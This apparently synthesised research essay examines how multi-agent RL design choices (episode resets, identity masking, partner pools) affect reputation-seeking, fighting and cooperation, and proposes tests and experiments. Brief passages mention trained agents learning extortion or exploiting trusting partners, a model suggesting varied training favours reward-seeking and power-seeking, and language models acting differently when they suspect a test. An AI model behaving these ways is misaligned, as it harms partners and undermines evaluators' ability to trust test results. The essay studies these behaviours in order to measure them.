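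Pressure led to cooperation in this experiment because giving in to pressure in the Prisoner's Dilemma means cooperating, and both agents do well when both give in. In Chicken, an agent applies pressure by playing hawk, so two agents that pressure each other fight. The LOLA agents described earlier fought each other for this reason. Weis and colleagues tested only the Prisoner's Dilemma, so their result is not evidence that a varied pool would reduce fighting in Chicken.

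Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to extort before they learned to cooperate. An agent may end up as an extorter if its training stops too early or if it trains only with partners that adapt without resisting.

Trained agents may also cooperate selectively. Defecting earns an agent the most reward against a partner that always cooperates, and training against the fixed strategies in the pool teaches agents to find such replies. An agent that cooperates well with other learners might therefore exploit a simple program or a trusting person that keeps cooperating. This is an inference from the incentives. Designers would miss such exploitation if they looked only at how learners treat each other.

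Extortion relies on something close to a reputation for resolve with a single partner. The agent refuses to cooperate now, at some loss to itself, so that the partner will expect it to keep refusing unless they give more.

### Learning whom to trust

Baker created variety by changing the agents' rewards instead of adding fixed strategies. In each episode, the environment divided the agents into random groups whose members received random shares of each other's rewards. Agents saw only a noisy version of these shares. The amount of noise differed between agents, so one agent might know its partner was a friend while the partner was unsure. An agent that can't tell whether its partner is a friend or a rival has to judge by how the partner behaves.

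The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs were double those used here. For testing, Baker removed the sharing and the noise, so each agent earned only its own reward. The agents still cooperated with copies of themselves, and they defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

This reciprocity depended on agents having different information. When both agents saw the same noisy values with the same amount of noise, they ended up always defecting. When they saw different values with the same amount of noise, they cooperated with each other, but often also with a partner that always defected. Reciprocity never appeared when agents in a group shared rewards equally and knew exactly who was in the group.

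In most of Baker's experiments, each agent had a 10% chance of being replaced in an episode by a version from earlier in training. Baker found that this made the emergence of reciprocity much more stable. It is an easy way to add diversity because the old versions already exist, but they use only strategies that training has already produced.

In the three-agent game, each agent received a new random identity vector in every episode, so agents could recognize one another within an episode but not afterward. In the hold-out test described earlier, they used what they had seen a partner do to others. Agents trained with random sharing but no noise failed this test, and so did the selfish agents.

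The prior-rapport test was harder. An agent first played a few steps with a trained partner, then watched that partner play a third agent that always defected, and finally played both. It should have cooperated with the familiar partner and defected against the third agent. It cooperated more with the familiar partner, by up to 60% in some runs, but far from perfectly. The test may have been hard partly because the familiar partner had probably just defected against the third agent, and an agent that simply counted defections would hold this against it. Agents learned to pass only if training included both noise and frequent play against past versions.

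Both tests measure reputation-using. To detect reputation-seeking, Baker would have had to vary whether later partners could see the tested agent's actions. Still, partners that track behavior raise *D*, which gives an agent more incentive to manage its own reputation.

Baker also reports, without giving figures, that reputation emerged much more stably when agents had antisocial preferences, meaning they could gain from others' losses. One possible reason is that mistaking an enemy for a friend does more damage than mistaking a selfish stranger for one. If the finding holds more widely, adding hostile partners to a training pool would make agents more inclined to track each other's records, which would increase the reward for having a fearsome record.

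Another of Baker's environments shows why a designer should also check who benefits from cooperation. Three simulated agents competed for food that could keep only two of them alive, and they could attack each other. Agents trained with uncertain sharing died less often than selfish agents. However, with enough uncertainty in training, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, because the other two had formed a coalition and mostly kept it from the food. As in the pecking orders, there was less conflict overall, but the weakest agent was worse off.

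### Methods for working with strangers

Much of the work on unfamiliar partners concerns zero-shot coordination. Agents that train together often develop habits that outsiders can't guess. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) call these habits "handshakes" in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. In a card game, for example, a hint about a red card might come to mean that the partner should discard its oldest card.

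The usual test for private conventions is cross-play, which *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes. Researchers train agents in separate runs and then pair agents from different runs. If these pairs score much worse than agents that trained together, the agents are probably relying on conventions that only their training partners share.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced a training method called Other-Play to prevent this. Suppose two agents score only if they pull the same one of ten levers, nine of which are worth 1 point and one 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, but two agents from different runs then match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-Play randomly relabels the game for one partner during training, but only in ways that leave the game unchanged. A habit of pulling the third lever then stops working, because the partner's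 third lever is a different one. The agents learn to pull the 0.9 lever, which both can identify without a prior agreement.

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, Other-Play shuffled the card colors during training, since swapping them doesn't change the game. The method requires the designer to know which relabelings leave a game unchanged, and Cui and colleagues point out that finding them is computationally hard. They instead trained a series of agents, each learning to play well with the agent one level below, and got competitive results in Hanabi.

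DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced fictitious co-play in 2021. The method trains many partners separately, keeps both their finished and earlier versions, and then trains a new agent to work well with all of them. The earlier versions act as less skilled partners.

Other recent methods aim to help agents coordinate with partners they haven't trained with. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) builds on Other-Play and lets agents see what their partner is attending to, so they can settle on the same choice without a prior convention. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) has language models write strategies as Python functions in separate runs. The runs can't communicate, so the method relies on shared written rules. A critic checks each player's function against these rules without seeing the other player's function.

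Cross-play can still overstate how well agents work with unfamiliar partners, because separate runs of one method use the same code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) therefore examines how well these methods perform when implementation details differ.

All of these methods were built for partners with the same goal. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) defines the problem with one reward function shared by all agents, and the language-model study uses fully cooperative games. When two agents share a reward, neither can gain at the other's expense, so neither has a reason to intimidate the other.

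### What these methods would do in Chicken

In Chicken, an arbitrary convention can prevent fights. Suppose agents that train together learn that whoever is listed first plays hawk and the other plays dove. They never fight and average 1.5 points. If a designer treated the order as a meaningless label and shuffled it separately for each agent, as Other-Play would, the convention would stop working. Agents that each pursued their own reward would then escalate at the 15% rate calculated earlier for agents that can't tell each other apart.

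But a private convention can be even worse when strangers meet. Suppose half of all training runs produce agents that play hawk when listed first, and the other half produce agents that do so when listed second. Two agents from different runs will follow the same convention half the time. In a quarter of meetings both will play hawk, and in the remaining quarter both will play dove.

| How identical or separately trained agents decide who yields | Meetings in which both play hawk | Average payoff |
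|---|---|---|
| One convention that both know | 0% | 1.50 |
| Conventions from separate runs | 25% | −1.75 |
| No convention, each agent pursues its own reward | 15% | −0.77 |
| No convention, agents maximize their combined reward | 1.3% | 0.17 |

Removing arbitrary conventions therefore helps agents that will meet strangers but harms agents that will stay with their training partners. The last row shows why results from shared-reward games may not carry over to games where each agent pursues its own reward. Agents that maximize their combined reward play hawk 12% of the time, but an agent among them that pursued its own reward would gain by always playing hawk.

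The best solution would be a rule that strangers can work out for themselves. A designer could make the prize visibly more valuable to one agent than to the other, which would give both a reason to expect that agent to take it. This works like the 0.9 lever. Signals that agents control are less reliable in a contest. For instance, if partners yield to whoever watches the prize more closely, every agent has a reason to watch it closely.

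These figures come from the payoffs. The tests of zero-shot methods described above used shared-reward games, so they don't show how often agents trained with those methods would fight. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) includes games in which players' interests differ, but it evaluates language models in self-play and doesn't test a method for training agents to play with strangers. It compares the models' scores with those of a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which each player randomizes independently and none can gain by changing strategy alone. A higher score without communication indicates that the players are coordinating in some other way.

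A designer can use a similar comparison to check whether a mask works in Chicken. If identical agents choose independently and nothing indicates which of them should yield, their average payoff can't exceed 0.17 in the long run, however often they play hawk. A higher average means they have found a way to tell their roles apart.

### Whether varied training favors general strategies

Partner diversity may also influence which habits a network learns. If an agent trains with one partner for 100,000 episodes, it can use all of them to learn a response to that partner. If the episodes are split evenly among 1,000 partners, it has only 100 in which to learn a response to each, but it can still use all 100,000 to improve a habit that helps with most partners, such as starting tough and backing down if the partner doesn't yield.

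The essay *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a mathematical model of reward-seeking, meaning that an AI reasons about how to get reward and then acts on that reasoning. The alternative is to learn a separate skill for each environment. In the mathematical model, each approach becomes more common when it earns more reward, and practice in one environment can improve performance in others.

With only one environment, reward-seeking can become dominant if it starts with an advantage and the skill specific to that environment improves slowly, or if reward-seeking improves fast enough to catch up. Adding environments favors reward-seeking further if what the model learns about it transfers at least as well as environment-specific skills do. Even a rare tendency to seek reward can then become dominant if training is varied enough. A footnote suggests that the same reasoning could apply to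 other broadly useful patterns, such as seeking power.

The model does not establish that real training works this way. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task without reward-seeking does not improve performance on that task with reward-seeking, which the essay calls probably unrealistic. General habits are also not necessarily harmful. One commenter gives arithmetic as an example of a skill that transfers well without being reward-seeking.

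Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Such measurements could help test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If the hypothesis extends to toughness, training with varied partners would favor toughness only if it paid off against enough of them. If most partners punished it, diversity should instead favor a general habit of avoiding fights.

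A trait also has to appear before training can reinforce it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, an evolutionary biology formula that relates a trait's spread to its correlation with reproductive success, to training by replacing reproductive success with reward. In a small simulated example, a trait correlated with reward became more common, but a trait that no action showed at the start could not spread. This fits the language models in the pricing experiment that rarely tried a price war and never learned to start one.

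Adding partners that provoke an agent can lead to its first fights, after which the payoffs determine whether the habit spreads.

### Choosing the partners in the pool

Whether an agent learns to be tough depends largely on how many of its partners reward toughness. One such partner is the bluffer, which plays hawk until its partner does the same, then yields for the rest of the episode. Suppose an agent can't tell bluffers from stubborn partners that always play hawk. With the Chicken payoffs used earlier, playing hawk once against a stubborn partner and then yielding loses 8 points compared with yielding from the start. Against a bluffer, playing hawk throughout an episode of *n* rounds gains 7*n* − 15 points by the same comparison. That is 55 points in a ten-round episode, so testing is worthwhile on average if more than 13% of these partners are bluffers.

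Reciprocal partners create a similar incentive to try cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose some partners play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. Compared with always defecting, an agent that cooperates first and then copies its partner loses 1 point against a defector but gains *n* − 2 points against a tit-for-tat partner over *n* rounds.

| Rounds with the same partner | Share of tit-for-tat partners needed for cooperation to pay | Share of bluffers needed for a test fight to pay |
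|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 57% |
| 5 | 25% | 29% |
| 10 | 11% | 13% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Both thresholds fall at nearly the same rate as episodes get longer, so longer episodes make both cooperation and toughness easier to learn. With these payoffs, a designer can't encourage one and prevent the other through episode length alone, but the mix of partners gives more control. For example, to encourage cooperation but not toughness when both games have ten-round episodes, the designer could make well over 11% of partners reciprocal in the Prisoner's Dilemma and keep bluffers well below 13% of the partners that open with hawk in Chicken.

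If the designer leaves out bluffers and the agent meets only stubborn hawks, it learns to yield to every threat, and a bluffer could later exploit it. Adding a small share of bluffers won't fix this, because below the threshold the agent still does best to yield. The designer has to decide whether an agent that bluffers can exploit is worse than one that tests its partners by fighting.

If too many partners in the training pool always yield, agents learn plain aggression even when nobody can build a reputation, because playing hawk against these partners earns 5 points every time. Partners that punish attacks can counteract this, but tit-for-tat is too mild in this version of Chicken. An agent that attacks once gets 5 points, then loses 2 by yielding to the retaliation, and is still 3 points ahead.

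Suppose the other partners play dove unless attacked, in which case they play hawk for a set number of rounds. A single attack then loses points overall only if the punishment lasts at least three rounds, as shown below for an attack in the first round of ten.

| Rounds of punishment | Net result of one attack | Share of always-yielding partners above which a first attack pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | Always pays |
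| 2 | +1 | Always pays |
| 3 | −1 | 2% |
| 5 | −5 | 9% |
| 9 | −13 | 21% |

Longer punishment therefore lets a pool contain more yielding partners without rewarding attacks. It also makes accidents more damaging, because an agent that plays hawk once while exploring can lose many points afterward. An agent that attacks near the end of an episode may escape most of the punishment, so the designer should check the final rounds separately.

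Fixed strategies are safer than learners in the punishing role. A punisher in Chicken gets 5 points whenever its partner yields, so a learner in this role would have a reason to keep punishing after the set period, or to attack without provocation. Fixed punishers that return to playing dove also let the agent learn that peaceful play restores cooperation.

The mix of partners can change during training because some partners are learning too. An agent that has learned to test its partners opens with hawk and yields if the partner doesn't back down, so it is a kind of bluffer itself. If learners make up half the pool, as they did for Weis and colleagues, this habit could push the share of bluffers far above the threshold even if the designer included none. Each learner would then have more reason to test the others and to hold out for longer when tested. A designer should therefore recalculate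 the shares during training from how all partners, including the learners, currently behave.

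## Testing whether a trained agent seeks a reputation

An agent that fights at a loss may be seeking a reputation by trying to impress later partners. Alternatively, it may fight everyone it meets, hit back at anyone who attacks it, or fight because its current partner's record suggests that the partner will back down. These four behaviors can look the same in a single contest. A designer can tell them apart by freezing the agent's weights, so that it stops learning, and then repeating a contest from the same saved state with one circumstance changed.

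### How the Zurich experiment isolated the motive

Engelmann and Fischbacher's helping game is a good model for such tests because the researchers varied who could see a donor's record and kept the immediate payoffs the same.

They ran five sessions of 80 periods each. After period 40, the two halves of the group swapped public and private records, and the software cleared all scores. Everyone knew about the switch from the start, so neither half had reason to feel disadvantaged, and the researchers could compare each person's choices with and without an audience. When the recipient's record was public, donors helped at these rates:

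| Session | Donor's own record public | Donor's own record private | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 45% | 27 |
| 2 | 78% | 42% | 36 |
| 3 | 70% | 22% | 48 |
| 4 | 66% | 27% | 39 |
| 5 | 86% | 49% | 37 |

People in the same session influence one another, so the researchers treated the five sessions, rather than the 3,200 individual decisions, as independent observations. If visibility made no difference, the results would favor the public record in all five sessions about 3% of the time (1 in 32). The average difference is 37 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 28 to 47 calculated from the five session differences.

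Other details also suggest that players helped strategically. Players earned the most when their score was four, meaning they had helped in four of their last five decisions. Four was the most common public score, while the most common private score was zero. Donors with public records helped more when their score was below four and less when it was above four, but donors with private records did not. Helping declined only in the last two periods, and nearly all of the decline came from players with public records who had helped at least twice as often when others could see their record as when others could not.

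Donors still helped 32% of the time when both records were private. The strategic part of helping is therefore the public rate minus the private rate. Similarly, an agent's total fight rate overstates how much it fights for its reputation.

### Six tests

For an agent trained in Chicken, a useful test partner is a script that always plays hawk and then leaves for good. The agent has already seen it play hawk, against itself or others. With the payoffs used earlier, fighting this partner earns the agent 8 points less than yielding, and the agent could recover those points only in games with other partners.

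| What the designer changes | Result that counts |
|---|---|
| Whether later partners will learn of the contest | More fights when they will: reputation-seeking |
| Whether any encounters are still to come | Fewer fights in the last one: reputation-seeking |
| Whether partners can see the agent's own record | More fights when they can: reputation-seeking |
| Whether the agent can see its partner's record | Fights depend on what the record contains: reputation-using |
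| Which record the agent carries, by swapping identities midway | Fights depend on the new record, but only if partners can see it: reputation-seeking |
| Whether names last again after anonymous training | A gap between observed and unobserved fighting appears at once or unusually fast: the habit survived anonymity |

The most direct test is to vary whether later partners will learn of the contest. A generally aggressive agent fights equally often either way. To identify retaliation, the designer can run the test once with a partner that has attacked the agent and once with a partner that has attacked only others. An agent that merely retaliates fights more against the partner that attacked it, and whether later partners will learn of the contest doesn't affect how often it fights.

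In *The value of vengefulness*, Benard (2015) found that people playing a Hawk–Dove game became more aggressive when they could earn a reputation for hitting back, but not when they could earn one for attacking first. A test that never provokes the agent could therefore miss reputation-seeking that appears only when the agent is attacked.

The agent must be able to tell whether anyone will find out what it did, for example from a flag in its observations, and it must have trained in both situations. An agent that always trained with observers may keep fighting without them out of habit. In that case, the designer can train matched agents without observers and compare the two groups. This comparison shows whether the reputational incentive produced the fighting, but not whether an agent considers in each contest if it is being observed.

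The immediate payoffs also have to stay the same. Szekely and Gambetta (2020), in *Does information about toughness decrease fighting?*, timed how long people could hold a painful sitting position against a wall, once before they knew that toughness would matter in a later game and once after. Comparing the two results would not isolate the wish to look tough, because the researchers paid people for each second only in the first test.

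Comparing the last encounter with an earlier one only works if the episode has a fixed end and the agent can see how much time is left. The comparison should include the very last encounter, because the Zurich players kept helping until two periods before the end. The designer should also use partners that never return. Otherwise, in the last encounter the agent loses both its audience and the chance to intimidate the same partner again, and any change in its behavior could be due to either loss.

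Hiding or showing the agent's whole record may change how often partners challenge it, and so how often it has a chance to fight. Tingley and Walter avoided this problem by asking defenders, before they learned whether the challenger had entered, what they would do if challenged. A designer can do the same with a network by forcing a challenge in a copy of the environment and recording the probability that the agent fights. This also shows whether an agent that rarely fights because it has deterred everyone would fight if challenged. The designer should report how much of the record partners can see, since a longer visible history could undo deterrence in Berger and De Silva's model.

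Comparing how the agent treats partners with tough and weak records is a better way to measure whether it responds to a partner's record than looking at its average fight rate. The average is a poor guide here, just as average helping was in Zurich.

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured how much small language models used their partners' reputations and how much they sought reputations of their own in single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Models trained to reason step by step cooperated 53 points more often with high-scoring partners than with low-scoring ones. Telling these models that future opponents would see their choice raised cooperation by only 12 points. For ordinary instruction-following models, the differences were 37 and 4 points. So the models used reputations much more than they sought them. But each trial had only one round, so the 12-point and 4-point differences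 measure how the models reacted to a statement about future opponents. The study also did not include fighting.

Swapping identities midway gives the agent another agent's name and record. If the agent fights for the sake of its reputation and can see its record, it should adjust to the new one, as the Zurich donors did when their public scores moved away from four. An agent that inherits a weak record should fight more if partners forgive a past retreat after one fight, and less if they never forgive it. The designer can also swap the names of two partners. If the agent keeps treating each partner as before, it must be recognizing them by something other than their names.

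Restoring lasting names after anonymous training tests whether that training removed the agent's habit of fighting for a reputation or only its opportunity to build one. The designer first restores the names with the agent's weights frozen and repeats the observer test. Then the designer lets the agent learn again and counts how many updates it needs to reach a given difference between observed and unobserved fighting. If it needs far fewer than a newly initialized agent trained with lasting names, anonymity was suppressing toughness that returns easily. During anonymous training, the agent should see random names instead of an empty name field, because a network's response to an input it has never used can be arbitrary.

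### Measures and a worked example

The main measure is the observed-minus-unobserved fight rate, which is the share of contests the agent fights when later partners will learn what it did, minus the share it fights when they won't. The payoff the agent gives up per fight (*c* in the break-even condition) distinguishes investing in a reputation from ordinary exploitation, because an agent that plays hawk against a dove gives up nothing.

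The escalation rate is the share of contests in which both sides fight, and it can move in the opposite direction from the main measure. A visible record gives an agent a reason to fight, but it also lets weaker partners see whom to avoid. Szekely and Gambetta found that credible information about toughness reduced fighting, while Benard found that the chance to earn a reputation increased aggression. Szekely and Gambetta point out that Benard's participants unknowingly played against simulated partners with fixed strategies. The experiment therefore shows how people acted, but not how contests between real people would have ended. For the same reason, a designer can measure an agent's motive with scripted partners, but measuring escalation requires partners that respond to the agent.

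The following counts are invented. A designer trains eight groups that differ only in their random seed and tests one agent from each in 200 observed and 200 unobserved contests against the hawk partner.

| Training run (invented data) | Fights when observed | Fights when unobserved | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | 60 | 32 |
| 2 | 96 | 52 | 22 |
| 3 | 58 | 54 | 2 |
| 4 | 140 | 64 | 38 |
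| 5 | 88 | 60 | 14 |
| 6 | 116 | 56 | 30 |
| 7 | 62 | 58 | 2 |
| 8 | 108 | 68 | 20 |
| All | 792 of 1,600 (49.5%) | 472 of 1,600 (29.5%) | 20 |

The eight differences have a standard deviation of 13.4 points, so the standard error of their average is 13.4/√8, or 4.7. With eight runs, the 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors on each side of the average, from about 9 to 31 points. Contests from the same run share one trained network, so treating all 3,200 contests as independent would give an interval that is too narrow, from 17 to 23 points.

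On average, these agents seek a reputation, but 29.5% of their unobserved contests also end in a fight, which reputation can't explain. An agent gives up 8 points when it fights, and observers make fights about 20 percentage points more common, so being observed leads the agents to give up an extra 1.6 points per contest. This effect is almost zero in runs 3 and 7 and nearly twice the average in run 4.

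### What nobody has measured yet

No published study appears to have measured how episode resets, identity masking and partner diversity affect escalation among trained agents, either separately or together. The identity-noise test by Rachum and colleagues came closest, but it measured a difference in aggression. That difference can't be converted into an escalation rate, because it is zero both for a pair that always fights and for a pair that never does.

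The opponent-shaping experiments used Chicken, and the agents' payoffs show roughly how often they fought, but the experiments compared learning algorithms and did not vary masks or partner pools. The experiments on varied training by Baker and by Weis and colleagues measured cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Predictions about how the three training choices affect escalation therefore still rest on payoff calculations, theoretical models and experiments with people.

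### An experiment to separate the training choices

Training agents under every combination of the choices (a factorial design) would fill this gap by showing whether the effect of one choice depends on the others.

| Choice | One setting | The other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Episode reset | Memories and records carry over, and reward counts across episodes | Everything is cleared, and the last encounter terminates the episode |
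| Identity | Each agent keeps its name | Agents get new random names in every encounter |
| Partners | Many copies of a few strategies | The same number of partners with varied strategies |

This gives eight combinations. Running each in both Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, with eight seeds per game, requires 128 trained groups. All groups should have the same pool size, total number of encounters and amount of computation, so that a reset, for example, doesn't also mean less training.

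The Prisoner's Dilemma can be used to test whether a design choice that reduces toughness also reduces cooperation meant to build a reputation. The corresponding measure is the agent's cooperation rate when observed minus its rate when unobserved.

Before training begins, the designer should set aside a group of test partners that no agent will meet until testing, including scripted strategies and agents trained separately with other algorithms. Every trained agent then takes the same tests with these partners twice, first under its own training conditions and then with lasting names and observers. Without the second round, agents trained anonymously would be tested only anonymously and the others only with names, so the designer couldn't tell whether differences in behavior came from what the agents had learned or from what the test allowed.

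Researchers often use one-factor ablations, which change one choice at a time from a standard setup. These can mislead, as the break-even condition shows. In the Princeton game with *D* = 0.3, a fight has to return more than 90 points to be worthwhile.

| Return from the first fight | Eight challengers | Four challengers |
|---|---|---|
| All later partners learn of it | 294 | 126 |
| Half of them learn of it | 147 | 63 |

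Halving the audience or shortening the episode alone leaves the return above 90. Testing one change at a time could therefore show that neither stops the fighting, even though making both changes removes the incentive to fight.

If a full reset and a full mask are each enough to remove the incentive to build a reputation, a designer who starts with both and drops one at a time will see no change and may wrongly conclude that neither is useful.

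How masking and partner diversity interact may matter just as much. In Weis and colleagues' work, a varied pool of partners led to cooperation only when the partners were not labeled. Baker's agents tracked a familiar partner's reputation only if training combined uncertainty with frequent play against past versions of the agents. In Chicken, combining masking with varied partners could shift tough play to the first rounds of each episode, so their combined effect may also depend on episode resets.

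Payoffs can also change the result. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared agents whose rewards depended partly on reputation with agents that could only observe it. Both groups cooperated at similar levels when the dilemma was weak, but as it became stronger, the observers cooperated less than the other group. A test with only a weak dilemma would have missed this difference, so the most important combinations are worth repeating with different payoffs.

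The interaction between two choices, meaning how much one changes the effect of the other, is harder to measure than the average effect of one choice. If runs vary as much as in the invented example, 64 groups per game would give a margin of error of about 7 points for an average effect, about 13 for an interaction between two choices, and about 27 for the interaction among all three. Halving any of these margins takes four times as many groups. A designer with limited computing power may do better to drop one choice and run more seeds than to test all three with two or three seeds each.

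### How the tests can mislead

An agent that fights as much when observed as when unobserved may simply not have discovered the incentive to build a reputation. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) describes agents trained in a helping game where players also rated each other. In the settings where the best response depended on reputations, agents trained with standard learning algorithms treated every partner the same way. In one of these settings, they gave almost nothing to anyone. Agents trained with the researchers' own method, which calculates how an action changes an agent's reputation and through it later rewards, earned 99% of the full-cooperation payoff in that setting, so there was an incentive for the standard algorithms to find.

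A designer can guard against this by training an extra set of agents in a setup where fighting clearly increases total reward, and forcing some fights early in training so that the algorithm has something to reinforce. If the tests find no reputation-seeking even in these agents, failing to find it in other agents is uninformative.

Training too few seeds can also hide the habit. A designer who had trained only runs 3 and 7 in the invented example would have found a difference of 2 points and might have called the setup safe. The Zurich researchers would have had a similar problem with four sessions instead of five, because four sessions agree by chance 1 time in 16, which misses the usual 5% standard. The number of seeds matters even more when asking which agent dominates, because the answer varied almost arbitrarily between groups in the study by Rachum and colleagues.

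Test partners that resemble the training partners can make an agent's learned habits look like strategy. In those groups, for example, an agent would treat a test partner with an old number according to how the previous partner with that number had behaved. Giving the partner a new name only partly solves the problem if it still plays like the old one. The reserved partners should differ from the training partners in how they play, not just in their seed.

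Hidden identity cues can bias the result in either direction. If partners can recognize a supposedly anonymous agent, it still has a reason to look tough in the unobserved condition, which shrinks the measured difference between the observed and unobserved conditions. Cues that reveal the agent's true type can also weaken its incentive to build a reputation, as outside news does in Dilmé and Kolb's model. The classifiers described earlier can detect such cues.

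An agent may also respond to the wrong feature of the test. Engelmann and Fischbacher note that people with private records might have helped because the experimenter could still see what they did, and some language models behave differently when they suspect a test. For simpler agents, the flag for observers may have appeared in training mostly in longer episodes or with weaker partners. The designer can check for this by adding a second flag that appears equally often in the same kinds of episodes but doesn't affect who learns of the contest. If each flag makes the agent fight more, the agent isn't responding to the observers.

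## Counting the cooperation lost and keeping what can be kept

If the tests show that an agent fights to seem tough to later partners, hiding identities may stop it. But agents also cooperate to earn a good reputation, and anonymity can remove that motive too. A designer therefore has to measure how much anonymity reduces cooperation, and check whether some records can stay visible without rewarding toughness.

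### What anonymity did in Clean Up

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) measured the loss of cooperation in both people and trained agents. They used the game Clean Up, in which five players share a small grid world with an orchard and a river. Players earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Apples grow back more slowly as pollution builds up in the river. Cleaning the river benefits everyone, but the cleaner has to leave the orchard and misses out on apples. Players can also fine each other, at some loss to themselves.

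The researchers put 120 people into 24 groups, and each group played seven two-minute episodes under each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different color, and bars on the screen showed how much each had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked the same, and people saw only their own bar. Half the groups started with the identifiable condition and half with the anonymous one. The researchers also trained 120 agents under each condition and tested them in groups of five.

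| Average per group and episode | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality score | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

People and agents played with different settings, such as how fast apples grew, so their points aren't directly comparable. Anonymity reduced the group's points by 20% among people and 44% among agents.

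Anonymity also changed how groups divided the work. When players were identifiable, they shared turns in the river more evenly and kept less to separate parts of it. Groups that took turns more also earned more. The researchers estimate that turn-taking accounts for 47% of the extra points that identifiable agents earned, and 29% of the extra points for people. These shares are less certain than the overall effect of anonymity, because the researchers didn't control which groups took turns.

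The payoffs suggest why turn-taking might help. McKee and colleagues counted a person as cooperating in an episode if they cleaned for at least 76 steps.

| Situation | Average apples collected |
|---|---|
| One player defects, the other four cooperate | 466 for the defector |
| All five cooperate | 372 each |
| One player cooperates, the other four defect | 150 for the cooperator |
| All five defect | 110 each |

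These payoffs have the same order as in Chicken. Each player does best if the others clean, but cleaning alone is still better than letting the river fill up. Players therefore have to settle who will clean, as two agents in a contest have to settle who will yield. This is probably easier when they can tell each other apart. Anonymity may reduce cooperation both by removing a motive to cooperate and by making it harder to coordinate.

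### Where the agents' motive came from

The agents in Clean Up cared about their reputations because McKee and colleagues wrote this concern into their reward. An agent's reward at each step was

*r* = game points − *α* × (how far it is behind the group's average cleaning) − *β* × (how far it is ahead).

The values differed slightly between agents, averaging about 2.7 for *α* and 0.18 for *β*. Cleaning less than the group therefore reduced an agent's reward about 15 times as much as cleaning more than the group by the same amount. The comparison gave more weight to recent cleaning, with the weight falling by 3% per step.

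In the anonymous condition, agents received information about another player's cleaning only when that player was within nine squares. An agent in the orchard could fall behind players at the far end of the river without losing any reward. The experiment therefore shows how anonymity affects agents that already have a motive to keep up with their group, but not that making agents identifiable gives them this motive. McKee and colleagues note that agents trained only on their own game rewards generally fail in dilemmas like this one, so names and bars might have made little difference to such agents.

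The people came to the experiment already caring about their reputations. On a seven-point scale, they rated their concern about what others thought of their cleaning at 4.0 on average when they were identifiable and 1.8 when they were anonymous.

Identification improved cooperation here, whereas Weis and colleagues found that partner labels prevented it in their mixed training pool. Their labels removed the need to learn from a partner's behavior, and a partner could not change its label by acting differently. The bars in Clean Up showed what each player had recently done, so a player could improve its standing by cleaning. A designer who restores names to recover cooperation should therefore attach them to a record that changes with behavior, and check that the record affects the agent's reward.

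### Why a good rating rule is not enough

Many experiments give each agent a reputation that is either good or bad and update it by a fixed rule after every encounter. Under the simplest rule, image scoring, an agent gets a good reputation by cooperating and a bad one by defecting, whoever its partner was. The public records in Zurich were a form of image scoring.

A drawback of image scoring is that an agent gets a bad reputation for refusing to help a defector, just as it would for exploiting a cooperator. Standing rules avoid this by taking the partner's reputation into account. Under Simple Standing, an agent gets a bad reputation only if it defects against a partner with a good one. Stern Judging, a stricter rule, also gives a bad reputation to agents that cooperate with partners who have one.

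| What the agent did | Image scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with a good partner | Good | Good | Good |
| Cooperated with a bad partner | Good | Good | Bad |
| Defected against a good partner | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Defected against a bad partner | Bad | Good | Good |

In evolutionary models, where agents copy the strategies of successful agents, Stern Judging supports high levels of cooperation. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents that learn from their own rewards would cooperate as much. They trained ten Q-learners, paired at random, to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that cooperated lost 1 point and gave its partner 5. The environment assigned reputations by Stern Judging, with an error rate of one in a thousand.

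Evolutionary models predict about 70% cooperation in this setting. But after 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters each, the learners cooperated barely more than under a rule that gave everyone a bad reputation. Even when cooperating gave the partner 10 points, cooperation reached only about 40%. Cooperation stayed low because universal defection remains stable. If partners ignore reputations, no agent has a reason to earn a good one.

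Anastassacos and colleagues solved this by adding fixed agents that cooperated only with partners in good standing. When these made up about 20% of the population, the learners reliably cooperated too, and the same share was enough in populations of other sizes.

The break-even condition for toughness also explains this threshold. An agent loses 1 point (*c*) by cooperating and gains 5 points (*G*) from a partner that rewards a good reputation. Everyone can see the reputation, so *q* is 1. It lasts for one encounter, until the agent's next action replaces it, so *H* is also 1. *D* is the share of partners that respond to the reputation. Cooperating with a good partner is therefore worthwhile if *D* × 5 is greater than 1, so more than 20% of partners must respond. In a group of ten, two fixed agents make up 22% of a learner's possible partners.

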